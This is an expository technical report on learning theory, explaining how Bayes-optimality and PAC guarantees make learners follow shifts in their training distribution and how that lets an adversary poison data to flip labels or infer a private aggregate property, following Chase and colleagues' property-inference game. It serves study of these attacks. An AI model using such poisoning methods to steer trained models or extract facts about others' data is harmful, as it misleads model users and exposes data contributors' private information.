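# Near-Bayes-optimal learning guarantees and what they imply about data poisoning

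## What the guarantee says and why poisoning can exploit it

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A learning algorithm, or learner for short, builds the rule from labelled examples. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well such rules do on fresh examples. Some of its theorems show that, given enough data, certain learners come close to the lowest error that any rule could reach. To do this, a learner has to track the distribution of its training data, and anyone who supplies part of that data helps to set the distribution. This makes the learner open to data poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples in order to influence the trained model. Under the right conditions, the proof that a learner works well also shows that an outsider can steer it.

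*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) makes an argument of this kind for property inference, which means using a trained model to learn an aggregate fact about its training data, such as the share of records from women. The definition its theorem uses is more general and is not specific to property inference.

### Risk and the lowest attainable risk

Let D be a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is a label, 0 or 1. The risk of a classifier h on D is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

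Risk(h, D) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

An input does not always determine its label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give two reasons: people who label data make mistakes, and classes overlap. Their example of overlap is guessing a person's gender from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, any guess at that height is wrong at least 40% of the time. Which reason applies makes no difference to learning, which depends on the probability of label 1 given the input, q(x) = Pr[Y = 1 | X = x] (η(x) in their notation).

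The Bayes classifier gives each input its more probable label, which is 1 where q(x) is at least one half and 0 elsewhere. Its risk is called the Bayes risk, written Bayes(D), and no classifier has a lower risk. The excess risk of h is Risk(h, D) − Bayes(D). A learner cannot construct the Bayes classifier directly because it has only a sample, not the function q.

Chase and colleagues also use the signed certainty of an input, crt(x, D) = 1 − 2q(x). It is +1 where the label is surely 0, −1 where it is surely 1, and near zero where the two labels are almost equally likely. Choosing the less probable label at x raises the error there from the smaller of q(x) and 1 − q(x) to the larger, a difference of |1 − 2q(x)|. The excess risk of h is therefore the average of |crt(x, D)| over all inputs, with inputs where h agrees with the Bayes classifier counted as zero. Mistakes on inputs with certainty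 near zero add little to this average. For example, if 2% of examples have a certainty of size 0.2, a classifier that picks the less probable label on all of them adds only 0.004 to its excess risk (own calculation).

### The definition and its quantifiers

Definition 6 of Chase and colleagues runs as follows. Let ε and δ be functions that map each sample size n to a number between 0 and 1. A learner L is (ε, δ)-Bayes-optimal for a distribution D if, for every n, training L on n independent examples from D produces a model h whose excess risk is small,

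Risk(h, D) − Bayes(D) ≤ ε(n),

except on unlucky samples, which together have probability at most δ(n). The definition needs both allowances, for reasons that Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains for a closely related model. Rare inputs may never turn up in the sample, so some error has to remain; and the whole sample may be unrepresentative by bad luck, so some chance of failure has to remain too.

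The definition as written concerns a single distribution, which makes it easy to satisfy. Suppose label 1 is the more probable label at every input under D. A learner that ignores its data and always outputs 1 is (0, 0)-Bayes-optimal for D, and poisoning cannot change its output. So a guarantee on the clean distribution, the one that holds before any adversary acts, implies nothing about training on poisoned data. The theorem of Chase and colleagues makes a stronger assumption, that the learner is (ε, δ)-Bayes-optimal for a class of distributions that includes the poisoned ones. They do not restate the definition for a class, but the natural reading, which their proof uses, is that the same functions ε and δ apply to every distribution in the class.

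It matters whether the functions ε and δ are fixed before the distribution is chosen or may depend on it. A learner's excess risk may go to zero on every distribution, but there may be no limit on how much the speed varies between distributions. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) study guarantees whose constants may depend on the distribution, and they call the resulting rates universal, as opposed to uniform. They argue that any real learning problem involves one distribution, so a bound for the worst of all distributions is too pessimistic. That argument is weaker when an adversary can influence the distribution. A universal rate guarantees that excess risk on the adversary's chosen distribution will eventually be small, but someone judging a model trained on 5,000 examples needs to know whether it is small already. If an attack involves only a few distributions,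 the analysis can use the worst ε and δ among them, provided someone can bound them.

Requiring the guarantee to hold "for every n" demands little by itself. Both functions may equal 1 at small n, where the guarantee is empty, and the definition doesn't require them to shrink as n grows. Chase and colleagues remark only that they usually do. For some sensible-looking learners, ε never gets near zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which every input has label 1 with probability 0.9 and the learner copies the label of the nearest training example. Its risk stays at about 0.18 however large the sample, while the Bayes risk is 0.1. The strength of a guarantee therefore depends entirely on the two functions, and finding them is a separate task.

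The probability 1 − δ(n) is over the draw of the training sample. Many learners also make random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights, but Definition 6 leaves that randomness out (a later claim in the same paper takes the probability over both). With the remaining probability δ(n), the definition places no limit on the error. Even when the bound holds, it limits only an average over inputs, so it does not ensure the right label at any particular input, especially a rare or ambiguous one.

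The guarantee's largest omission is risk on any distribution other than D, the one the training sample comes from. Servedio defends using the same distribution for training and testing as the ordinary arrangement, and adds that experience may only help in surroundings like those that produced it. For example, an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list independent sampling and a fixed distribution among the theory's assumptions, and they call independence a strong one. Poisoning makes the learner train on a different distribution from the one its users care about, and the guarantee covers only the training distribution.

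### Realizable and agnostic PAC learning

Most published guarantees are probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees, a form Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. They have the same two tolerances, ε and δ, but they fix the tolerances and bound the number of examples needed, whereas Definition 6 fixes the number of examples, n, and bounds the tolerances.

In realizable PAC learning, some rule in a known class labels every example perfectly, so the Bayes risk is zero and every input that can occur has a signed certainty of +1 or −1. For any distribution over inputs, the learner must achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Poisoning usually violates the assumption that a perfect rule exists. If an adversary submits inputs that also occur in the clean data, but with the opposite label, no rule fits the combined data perfectly and the realizable guarantee no longer applies.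 The guarantee carries over only when some rule in the class fits both the clean examples and the poison.

Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption. The labelled examples may come from any distribution, including a poisoned one, and the learner must come within ε of the best rule in the class. This benchmark is a problem for an attack argument because the best rule in the class can be worse than the Bayes classifier. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split excess risk into estimation error, the gap between the learned rule and the best rule in the class, and approximation error, the gap between that best rule and the Bayes classifier. An agnostic guarantee controls only the estimation error.

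In a small example (own calculation), input a accounts for 20% of clean examples and input b for 80%, and each has label 1 with probability 0.6. An adversary contributes 5% of the training data, all of it copies of a with label 0. In the combined data, the probability of label 1 falls to 0.475 for a and stays at 0.6 for b, so the Bayes classifier labels a as 0. If the class contains only the two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1", a perfect agnostic learner still outputs "always 1", because label 1 makes up 57% of the combined data. The approximation error on the combined data is only 0.012, but it is the reason the poison doesn't change the agnostic learner's output, whereas a Bayes-optimal learner must label a as 0.

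An agnostic guarantee becomes a Bayes-optimal one when the hypothesis class contains the Bayes classifier. If the training data is poisoned, the class must contain the Bayes classifier for the combined clean and poisoned data. A class that suits the clean data may not contain that classifier.

### Poisoning and the training mixture

Write p for the adversary's share of the training data. Chase and colleagues use the same letter. Suppose the adversary draws its examples independently from a distribution D_A of its own choosing, and everyone else's examples come independently from the clean distribution D. Each example the learner receives then comes from D with probability 1 − p and from D_A with probability p. The whole training set is an independent sample from the training mixture

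D̃ = (1 − p)·D + p·D_A.

The adversary has replaced one distribution with another, but the examples are still sampled independently, so Definition 6 applies with D̃ in place of D. With probability at least 1 − δ(n), the model is within ε(n) of the best possible classifier for the mixture. The intuition, according to Chase and colleagues, is that a near-optimal learner "should adapt to distribution changes". Their formal game gives the adversary exactly pn examples, while under the mixture the number varies around pn from one sample to the next. This small mismatch is harmless in the example below.

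An adversary of this kind is weak because it knows the clean distribution but never sees the clean sample. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) call it data-oblivious and define it through a game in which the adversary submits its poison before anyone draws the clean examples. A data-aware adversary reads the clean sample before choosing its poison. They proved that for LASSO, a regression method that also selects relevant features, the data-aware adversary can change the selection in cases where the best data-oblivious adversary is much weaker.

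*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows most clearly how much an adversary can gain from seeing the training data. The adversary knows all m training examples and replaces roughly √m of them, up to logarithmic factors, with other correctly labelled examples. This can raise the probability of a chosen bad outcome, such as an error on one particular input, from a small value (at least one over a polynomial in m) to nearly 1, even though the fraction of examples replaced shrinks towards zero as m grows. An oblivious adversary who shifts the distribution by a vanishing amount could not do this to a majority vote at an input with a clear majority.

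Other results narrow the gap between the two adversaries. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, showed that knowing the sample gives essentially no advantage to an adversary that can only add data, whatever the algorithm. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every type of corruption. Deng and colleagues' result still stands, because they keep the learner fixed while Blanc and Valiant change it. The new learner collects a much larger sample and trains on a random part of it, so the adversary cannot tell which examples will count. Blanc and Valiant's bound on the larger sample grows with the fourth power of n. For n = 1,000, that is on the order of 10¹² examples before constants and other factors (own calculation), so the result matters more in principle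 than in practice. The bound also depends on how many ways the adversary can alter one example. Where that number is infinite, the equivalence can fail, and *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) gives an example for the task of learning a distribution from samples.

An attack built on Definition 6 should assume the weak adversary, because if that adversary succeeds, one who knows more can do at least as well by ignoring the extra knowledge. Definition 6 also stops applying once someone alters a sample after seeing it, because the result is no longer an independent draw from any distribution, as *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) points out. A proof of safety would need to assume the stronger adversary, since protection against an oblivious adversary may not extend to an aware one.

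### A majority vote at a single input

Suppose there is only one input, and its label is 1 with probability 0.6 on clean data. The learner predicts the majority label in its training data. The Bayes classifier predicts 1, the Bayes risk is 0.4, and the signed certainty is −0.2. The figures in this example are my own calculations unless a source is cited beside them.

Now an adversary supplies 20% of the training data, all labelled 0. The probability of label 1 in the training mixture is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below one half, so the Bayes classifier for the mixture predicts 0.

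By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by at least s with probability at most exp(−2ns²). Here the vote goes to label 1 only if the observed share of 1s reaches 0.5, which is 0.02 above its expectation, so the probability of this is at most exp(−2n × 0.02²) = exp(−0.0008n). At n = 5,000 this is exp(−4), or about 0.018, so the vote goes to the poisoned label, 0, with probability at least about 98%. A normal approximation shows that this bound is conservative.

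| Training examples n | Vote follows the poison: Hoeffding lower bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 99.997% |

If the adversary contributes exactly 1,000 of the 5,000 examples, as in the formal game of Chase and colleagues, only the clean labels are random, so the Hoeffding bound rises to 99.3%.

When the vote goes to 0, risk on clean data rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The model still meets the standard of Definition 6 because it is the Bayes classifier of the mixture and has zero excess risk there, although its excess risk on the clean distribution is 0.2. Collecting more data at the same p makes this outcome more likely, since 0 is the majority label in the mixture and a larger sample reflects that more reliably.

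The majority label flips only when 0.6 × (1 − p) falls below one half, that is, when the poisoned share p exceeds one sixth. With 10% poison, the probability of label 1 is still 0.54, so more data makes the correct answer more likely. For an input with label 1 in 90% of clean cases, flipping the majority would take more than 44% poison.

Replacing the majority vote with a cleverer rule would not solve the problem, because a mixture with 48% of 1s could also be entirely clean data from a population in which label 0 is more common. Samples from the two situations look exactly alike, so a learner that answers 1 in the poisoned case also answers 1 in the clean case, where it is wrong. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. Their "poisoned coin problem" is the same single-input case with a stronger adversary, who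 controls a share η of the data and also sees the label that the learner will have to predict. Any learner that does well on clean data has to switch from mostly answering 0 to mostly answering 1 as the probability of a 1 rises past one half. Somewhere during that switch, its answers change fast enough for a small shift in the data to matter, and there the adversary can force an excess error of order √η over the clean optimum, even if the learner randomizes its answers.

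A less accurate learner can be less affected by poisoning. For example, a learner that copies the label of one randomly chosen training example has a risk of 0.48 when trained on clean data, compared with 0.4 for the majority vote. With the same 20% poison, its risk on clean data rises by only 0.024, to 0.504, while the majority vote's rises by 0.2. The increase is smaller because this learner never followed the majority label closely.

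The size of ε(n) determines whether the guarantee alone implies that the poison succeeds. Answering 1 on the mixture has an excess risk of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. If ε(5,000) is 0.03, the guarantee implies that the learner gives that answer with probability at most δ(5,000). If ε(5,000) is 0.05, a learner can keep answering 1 and still meet the definition, so the guarantee doesn't prove that the attack works, though it may well work. With many inputs and an unfamiliar learner, it is harder to calculate the excess risk of ignoring the poison and the damage to clean accuracy, and so harder to tell when the guarantee forces the learner to follow the poison and how much harm can result.

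## Finding the error functions and the distributions they cover

A PAC guarantee's sample complexity, m(ε, δ), is the number of examples the learner needs for given tolerances. Setting m(ε, δ) equal to the available sample size n and solving for ε or δ gives the error functions. *Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) explains that analysts usually fix the failure probability and solve for the error, but they can also fix the error and see how fast the failure probability falls as n grows. The notation varies between sources. That paper writes δ for the error and η for the failure probability, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) writes α and β, and in Servedio's chapter n is the length of the input, not the sample size.

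### Inverting a bound

The easiest case is a class H with finitely many rules. Let the learner use empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means that it outputs the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data. ERM can pick a rule whose risk is ε or more above the best in the class only if the training data misjudges some rule's risk by at least ε/2. Hanneke and Moran apply Hoeffding's inequality to each rule, add up the probabilities, and get at most 2|H|·exp(−nε²/2), where |H| is the number of rules. This can be read in two ways:

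- with ε fixed, δ(n) = 2|H|·exp(−nε²/2);
- with δ fixed, ε(n) = √((2/n)·ln(2|H|/δ)).

The single-input example above has two rules, and the one that ignores the poison has an excess risk of 0.04 on the mixture. With n = 5,000 and δ fixed at 0.05, the bound gives ε = 0.042, which is slightly too large to prove that the poison succeeds with 95% probability. Fixing ε at 0.04 instead gives δ = 0.073, so the same bound proves that the poison succeeds with probability at least about 93% (own calculations). The direct calculation in that example gave 98% because it did not have to add up probabilities over rules.

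Infinite classes need another measure of size. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules on nine numerical features, d is 10. According to *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026), the best possible agnostic sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and ERM attains it. (*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, by Hanneke and Xu (2025), prints this formula with n where ε² belongs.) Early bounds for ERM had an extra factor of log(1/ε), which sharper techniques later removed, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). Solving for the error gives ε(n) of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). This leaves out a constant factor, which is needed to check an attack at a given n.

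Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* gives a version with constants. With probability at least 1 − δ₁, every rule in the class has a risk no higher than its training error plus √((8/n)(ln m(2n) + ln(4/δ₁))). Here m(2n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on 2n inputs, and it is at most (2en/d)^d. This compares a rule's risk with its own training error, so one more step is necessary to compare it with the best rule in the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, the best rule's training error exceeds its risk by more than √(ln(1/δ₂)/(2n)) with probability at most δ₂. ERM's training error is no higher than the best rule's, so the two terms add up to

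ε(n) = √((8/n)(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ₁))) + √(ln(1/δ₂)/(2n)), with δ = δ₁ + δ₂.

The middle column below evaluates this for d = 10 and δ = 0.05, split equally. The right-hand column shows how much of the bound could be slack. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2016) proves that for any learner there is a distribution on which its average excess risk is at least about a constant divided by √(n/d). A normal approximation, with d equally common inputs whose labels are slightly biased coin tosses, puts the constant near 0.17. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

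| Training examples n | Upper bound on ε(n), d = 10, δ = 0.05 | Average excess risk that no learner can beat on every distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 | 0.0005 |

The columns differ by a factor of 50 or more, and little of that difference arises because one is a 95% bound and the other an average. A failed proof at n = 5,000 is therefore weak evidence that the attack would fail.

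If ε is fixed instead, the guarantee changes much more abruptly with sample size. For ε = 0.1, the same bound guarantees nothing at 50,000 examples, but it puts the failure probability below 5% at 100,000 and below 10⁻¹⁷ at 200,000 (own calculation). The sample size needed for a proof therefore depends heavily on ε and very little on δ.

### Estimation error and approximation error

The ε(n) in the table bounds only the estimation error. Definition 6 also includes the approximation error, which more data does not reduce. If the approximation error is at most a on every mixture considered, the learner is (ε + a, δ)-Bayes-optimal for those mixtures. The class need not contain the Bayes classifier, but a must be small enough for the attack argument to hold.

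Poisoning can create approximation error where there was none. Suppose the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, the label is 1 with probability x, and the class consists of threshold rules, which give label 1 from some value upwards. On clean data the Bayes classifier is the threshold at 0.5. An adversary then supplies 5% of the training data, all with label 0 and inputs between 0.6 and 0.7. In the mixture, label 0 is more probable throughout that band, so the Bayes classifier switches to 1 at 0.5, back to 0 at 0.6 and to 1 again at 0.7. No threshold rule can do this, and the best one is the threshold at 0.7, with an approximation error of 0.0095 (own calculation). A perfect agnostic learner would therefore change its labels from 1 to 0 throughout the band, and also between 0.5 and 0.6, where the adversary placed no data.

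In other cases the class still fits after poisoning. Chase and colleagues poison the data with inputs that have some chosen property, all with label 1. The Bayes classifier of the mixture keeps its clean labels on inputs without the property. Among inputs with the property, it gives label 1 to every input whose clean signed certainty is at or below a cut-off that depends on the amount of poison. Suppose the clean labels follow a logistic model, in which the log-odds of label 1 are a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, and the property is one of the features. Raising the weight on that feature moves the cut-off exactly as required, so the linear rules contain the Bayes classifier of every such mixture (own derivation). This argument doesn't apply if the property is not a feature, as is the case for one property that Chase and colleagues target, the sentiment of an email in a spam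 filter's training data.

Approximation error is zero if the class contains every possible rule. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations of values, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, and ERM takes a majority vote within each combination. With δ = 0.05, the finite-class formula gives ε = 0.53 at 5,000 examples, 0.12 at 100,000 and 0.038 at a million (own calculation). This is a complete Bayes-optimality guarantee, and it holds for every distribution on those inputs, poisoned or not. But each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of combinations, which multiplies ε by about 1.4 for the same number of examples.

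### Slow and fast rates

The bounds so far shrink roughly like 1/√n, so halving ε takes about four times the data. This slow rate comes from inputs whose labels are close to a coin toss. Any procedure that tells whether a coin lands heads with probability ½ − γ or ½ + γ, with failure probability at most δ, needs at least (1/(8γ²))·ln(1/(8δ)) tosses. This is a standard lemma that Hanneke and Moran use, and it holds for γ below 0.2 and δ up to about 0.046. In the single-input mixture γ is 0.02, so for δ = 0.01 the bound is about 789 examples (own calculation). Halving γ quadruples the bound, because γ is squared.

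When some rule in the class makes no mistakes, the learner can discard any rule that makes one. A rule with risk ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses this for finite classes, where the probability that some rule with risk ε or more makes no mistakes on the examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. The resulting ε(n) is of order 1/n, a fast rate. With 1,000 rules, 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.002, while the agnostic formula gives 0.065 (own calculation).

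Between the two cases, the rate depends on L*, the risk of the best rule in the class. In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) constructed a learner whose excess risk over that rule is at most a constant times

√(L*(d + log(48/δ))/n) + (d + log(48/δ))/n,

and a lower bound of the same form shows that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their constant is 2·10⁸. With d = 10, L* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only after about 7·10¹⁶ examples (own calculation), so the theorem settles how the rate behaves and is no help with numbers.

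The formula shows how poisoning affects a fast rate. If a rule in the class labels the clean data perfectly, it errs only on poison, so L* on the training mixture is at most p. The leading term is then at most of order √(p·d/n), which exceeds the d/n term once n passes about d/p, or 200 examples for d = 10 and p = 0.05 (own calculation, omitting constants and δ). Applying the realizable rate to such a mixture assumes a much smaller ε than the theory supports.

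ERM can learn at a fast rate from noisy labels if one label is clearly more likely at every input. Massart's noise condition requires the signed certainty to have size at least c at every input. If the class also contains the Bayes classifier, the excess risk of ERM is of order d/(c·n), up to a logarithm. Here c is measured on the mixture, so the adversary influences it. Poison that barely flips a label leaves a smaller c than poison that flips it by a wide margin, which makes the learner's problem harder and ε worse. In the single-input example, 20% poison leaves a certainty of 0.04, and d/(c·n) improves on √(d/n) only when n exceeds d/c² = 625d. With 30% poison, the certainty is 0.16 and the threshold falls to 39d (own calculations, again without constants).

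### Why no error functions cover every distribution

No learner can have error functions that hold for every distribution and both tend to zero. The argument is the usual proof of a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose ε(n) and δ(n) did hold for every distribution. Excess risk never exceeds 1, so the learner's average excess risk would be at most ε(n) + δ(n). For any n, take 10n equally likely inputs and fix each one's label by a coin toss. The Bayes risk is zero because every input has a definite label. After n examples the learner has seen at most a tenth of the inputs and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its risk averages at least 0.45 over all possible labellings. For at least one labelling, then, its average risk is at least 0.45, which means ε(n) + δ(n) ≥ 0.45 at every n. The figures are this report's own calculations.

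This is compatible with a theorem that Charles Stone proved in 1977. He showed that some learners are universally consistent, which means that their average risk tends to the Bayes risk on every distribution. Stone's theorem fixes the distribution and then lets n grow, whereas the coin-toss argument picks a new distribution, with more inputs, for each n. His examples, as Bousquet and colleagues recount, include nearest-neighbour votes, kernel rules and histogram rules. For nearest neighbours, the number of voters has to grow with n while becoming a vanishing share of the sample, so the rule that copies a single neighbour is not universally consistent.

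Fixing the distribution still gives no guaranteed rate. Luc Devroye proved that for any learner and any function R(n) that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution with Bayes risk zero on which the learner's average risk is at least R(n) for infinitely many n. Bousquet and colleagues take this slow-rate theorem from a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. The proof uses an infinite list of inputs with coin-toss labels and spreads the probability so thinly along the list that after n examples the unseen inputs still have a total probability well above 2R(n). The learner gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, and averaging over the coin tosses shows that some fixed labelling keeps its average risk at or above R(n) infinitely often. The argument needs only a class whose rules can label any finite part of the list in every possible way.

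Rudin tells students in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that "finite data cannot replace knowledge". In a Bayes-optimality guarantee, that knowledge is the class of distributions for which the guarantee holds. Calling a learner (ε, δ)-Bayes-optimal has no definite meaning unless that class is specified.

### Uniform rates and rates for each distribution

Bousquet and colleagues worked out the best universal rates, whose constants may depend on the distribution, for problems in which some rule in the class has zero error or rules in the class come arbitrarily close to it. For any class of at least three rules, the best achievable rate is always exponential in n, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Thresholds on the whole numbers have an exponential rate, thresholds on the real line have a 1/n rate, and the class of all rules on the real line has an arbitrarily slow rate.

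Hanneke and Moran found four possible learning rates when no rule is perfect: exponential for finite classes, and nearly exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow for infinite ones. Hanneke and Xu studied the rate of ERM in particular, which is exponential for finite classes, faster than 1/√n for infinite classes with finite VC dimension, and at best arbitrarily slow for classes with infinite VC dimension.

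A class can have a fast rate on every distribution but no uniform rate. In one of Bousquet and colleagues' examples, the inputs are split into infinitely many groups, of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each rule labels some members of a single group 1 and everything else 0. On each distribution with a perfect rule, the error falls exponentially as the sample size n grows. But for any n, some group has more than 10n members, and the coin-toss argument applies within that group, so the worst distribution changes with n. This can also happen in Chase and colleagues' security game, because the adversary knows n before choosing its poison.

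The difference matters even with only two rules. In the single-input example, label 1 has probability 0.6 on clean data and all the poison has label 0. With 20% poison, the probability that the learner ignores the poison is at most 4·exp(−0.0008n). With 17% poison, label 1 has probability 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.498 in the mixture, the gap between the two rules falls to 0.004, and the bound becomes 4·exp(−0.000008n). Both rates are exponential, but the second bound needs 100 times as many examples to reach the same value, and at n = 5,000 it is still above 1 and guarantees nothing (own calculation). As the poison fraction p approaches one sixth from above, the required sample grows without limit. Someone who knows only that the rate is exponential on every mixture cannot tell which of these situations applies.

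An attack proof also has to cover several mixtures at once, because the adversary does not know the clean data's makeup and wants to infer something about it. Chase and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold on every mixture of clean examples with the property, clean examples without it, and inputs that have the property and carry label 1. This includes every frequency of the property and every amount of poison. For given values of p and of the two frequencies that the adversary wants to tell apart, the proof uses the guarantee on only two of these mixtures.

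### What can be certified for neural networks

VC bounds are uninformative for large neural networks at ordinary sample sizes. The VC dimension of these networks is at least on the order of the number of weights, so with a million weights and n = 50,000 training examples, it is many times larger than n. The class therefore contains rules for every labelling of some set of far more than n inputs, and the coin-toss argument rules out any uniform guarantee. A useful bound must depend on some property of the trained network.

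Compression is one way to do this. If a trained network fits into k bits, it is one of at most 2^k networks. Hoeffding's inequality, with a union bound over all of them, limits the risk to at most the training error plus √((k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a million weights of 16 bits each add 10.5 to the training error, which makes the bound useless. A network compressed to 1,000 bytes adds 0.24 (own calculations). A bound below the trivial level is called non-vacuous. Most of the published non-vacuous bounds for neural networks, including language models, use compression or PAC-Bayes, a related method that works with a probability distribution over networks.

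Such a bound limits the risk of one trained model on the distribution its training data came from. It does not yield an ε(n), because excess risk also depends on the Bayes risk, which nobody knows. It also doesn't cover the network the same learner would produce from another mixture.

Held-out accuracy has the same limitation, although it measures risk much more precisely. If a classifier errs on 20% of 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality places its risk between 18.6% and 21.4% with 95% confidence (own calculation). Its excess risk could still be anywhere from zero to 21.4%. A competing model with a lower error would prove that the excess risk is above zero. It could still be above zero if no such model is found, because the Bayes classifier might be a rule that none of the competitors can represent.

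More testing of the same kind does not help when inputs rarely repeat. Suppose there are ten billion equally likely inputs, and the label matches an obvious feature in 80% of cases. The exceptions might be random each time an input occurs, which makes the Bayes risk 0.2, or each input might have a fixed label, which makes the Bayes risk zero. With 5,000 training and 5,000 held-out examples, the chance that any input occurs twice is about 0.5%, and without a repeat the two situations produce the same kind of data (own calculation). A classifier that follows the feature has a held-out error of about 20% in both situations, but its excess risk is zero in the first and 0.2 in the second.

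Half the average rate at which two independent labels for the same input disagree is a lower bound on the Bayes risk. The labels disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability of label 1, and half of that is never more than the lowest possible error at the input. If second labels disagreed with the originals in 32% of cases, the Bayes risk would be at least 0.16, and the classifier with 20% held-out error would have an excess risk of at most about 0.054 (own calculation, which ignores sampling error in the disagreement rate). This works when the uncertainty comes from annotators who can label an item again, but not for a record such as a person's income, where asking a second time returns the same answer.

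## Deriving an attack from the guarantee

Once someone has error functions that hold on the right mixtures, turning them into an attack takes Bayes' rule, an identity about excess risk and Hoeffding's inequality. Chase and colleagues carry this out for property inference. (Chase and colleagues published the conference version in 2022 with their names in the reverse order, so later papers cite it as Mahloujifar et al.)

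### The property inference game

Let f be a yes/no property of a record, with f(x) = 1 when record x has it. The property need not be one of the learner's input features or be related to the label. In one of Chase and colleagues' examples, several small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one of them wants to know how negative the others' emails are in tone.

Write D₊ for the distribution of labelled records with the property and D₋ for the distribution of those without it. If a share t of clean records has the property, the clean distribution is

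D_t = t·D₊ + (1 − t)·D₋.

Changing t changes only how common the property is. A record with the property has the same label probabilities at every value of t.

The game has five steps:

1. A challenger tosses a fair coin to choose between two shares, t₀ and a larger t₁, and draws (1 − p)n clean records from the corresponding distribution.
2. The adversary, who has not seen those records, submits pn records of its own.
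3. The challenger trains the model on all n records.
4. The adversary sends the model inputs of its choice and receives only the predicted labels.
5. The adversary guesses which share the challenger used, and wins if the guess is right.

A blind guess is right half the time, so an attack has to do clearly better than that. Strictly, the guess is about the share in the population, and the share among the clean records drawn varies a little around it.

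The adversary knows n, p, t₀, t₁ and the training algorithm. It can also draw unlimited records from D₊ and D₋, which show what each group looks like but not how common the property is in the challenger's data. Chase and colleagues defend this sampling assumption for emails, since anyone can collect positive and negative ones, and leave its removal to future work. The two-world test is older than their paper. According to *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025), the original formalization of property inference already used it, and poisoning came later.

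### The distributions the guarantee must cover

In the proof, the adversary draws inputs from the clean distribution of records with the property, X₊, and gives every one of them label 1. The guarantee has to hold, with the same ε and δ, on every distribution of the form

α₁·(X₊, 1) + α₂·D₊ + α₃·D₋,

where the three weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Chase and colleagues call this family D_f. The training mixture for a share t belongs to it, with α₁ = p, α₂ = (1 − p)t and α₃ = (1 − p)(1 − t).

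The derivation depends on the poisoned members, those with α₁ > 0. All the clean mixtures of D₊ and D₋ have the same Bayes classifier, so a learner that always output it would be optimal on all of them and reveal nothing about t (own observation). Chase and colleagues also note that the leak need not exist without poisoning.

### How the poison moves the Bayes label

Take an input x that has the property, and let r(x) be its probability among records with the property. (This treats inputs as discrete, as Chase and colleagues do for simplicity.) The poison contributes x to the training mixture with probability p·r(x), always with label 1. The clean data contributes x with probability t(1 − p)·r(x), and a fraction q(x) of those records have label 1. Dividing the probability of x with label 1 by the total probability of x gives

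Pr[label 1 | x] = [p + t(1 − p)·q(x)] / [p + t(1 − p)].

The factor r(x) cancels because the adversary samples inputs with the property in their natural proportions. Inputs without the property receive no poison and keep their original label probabilities.

The Bayes classifier of the mixture assigns label 1 where this probability is at least one half. Substituting q(x) = (1 − crt(x, D))/2 and rearranging turns that condition into

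crt(x, D) ≤ θ(t), where θ(t) = p / (t(1 − p)).

The signed certainty crt(x, D) is the surplus of 0s over 1s per clean record at x, and the threshold θ(t) is the number of poisoned records per clean record with the property. The Bayes label becomes 1 where the added 1s make up for the surplus of 0s.

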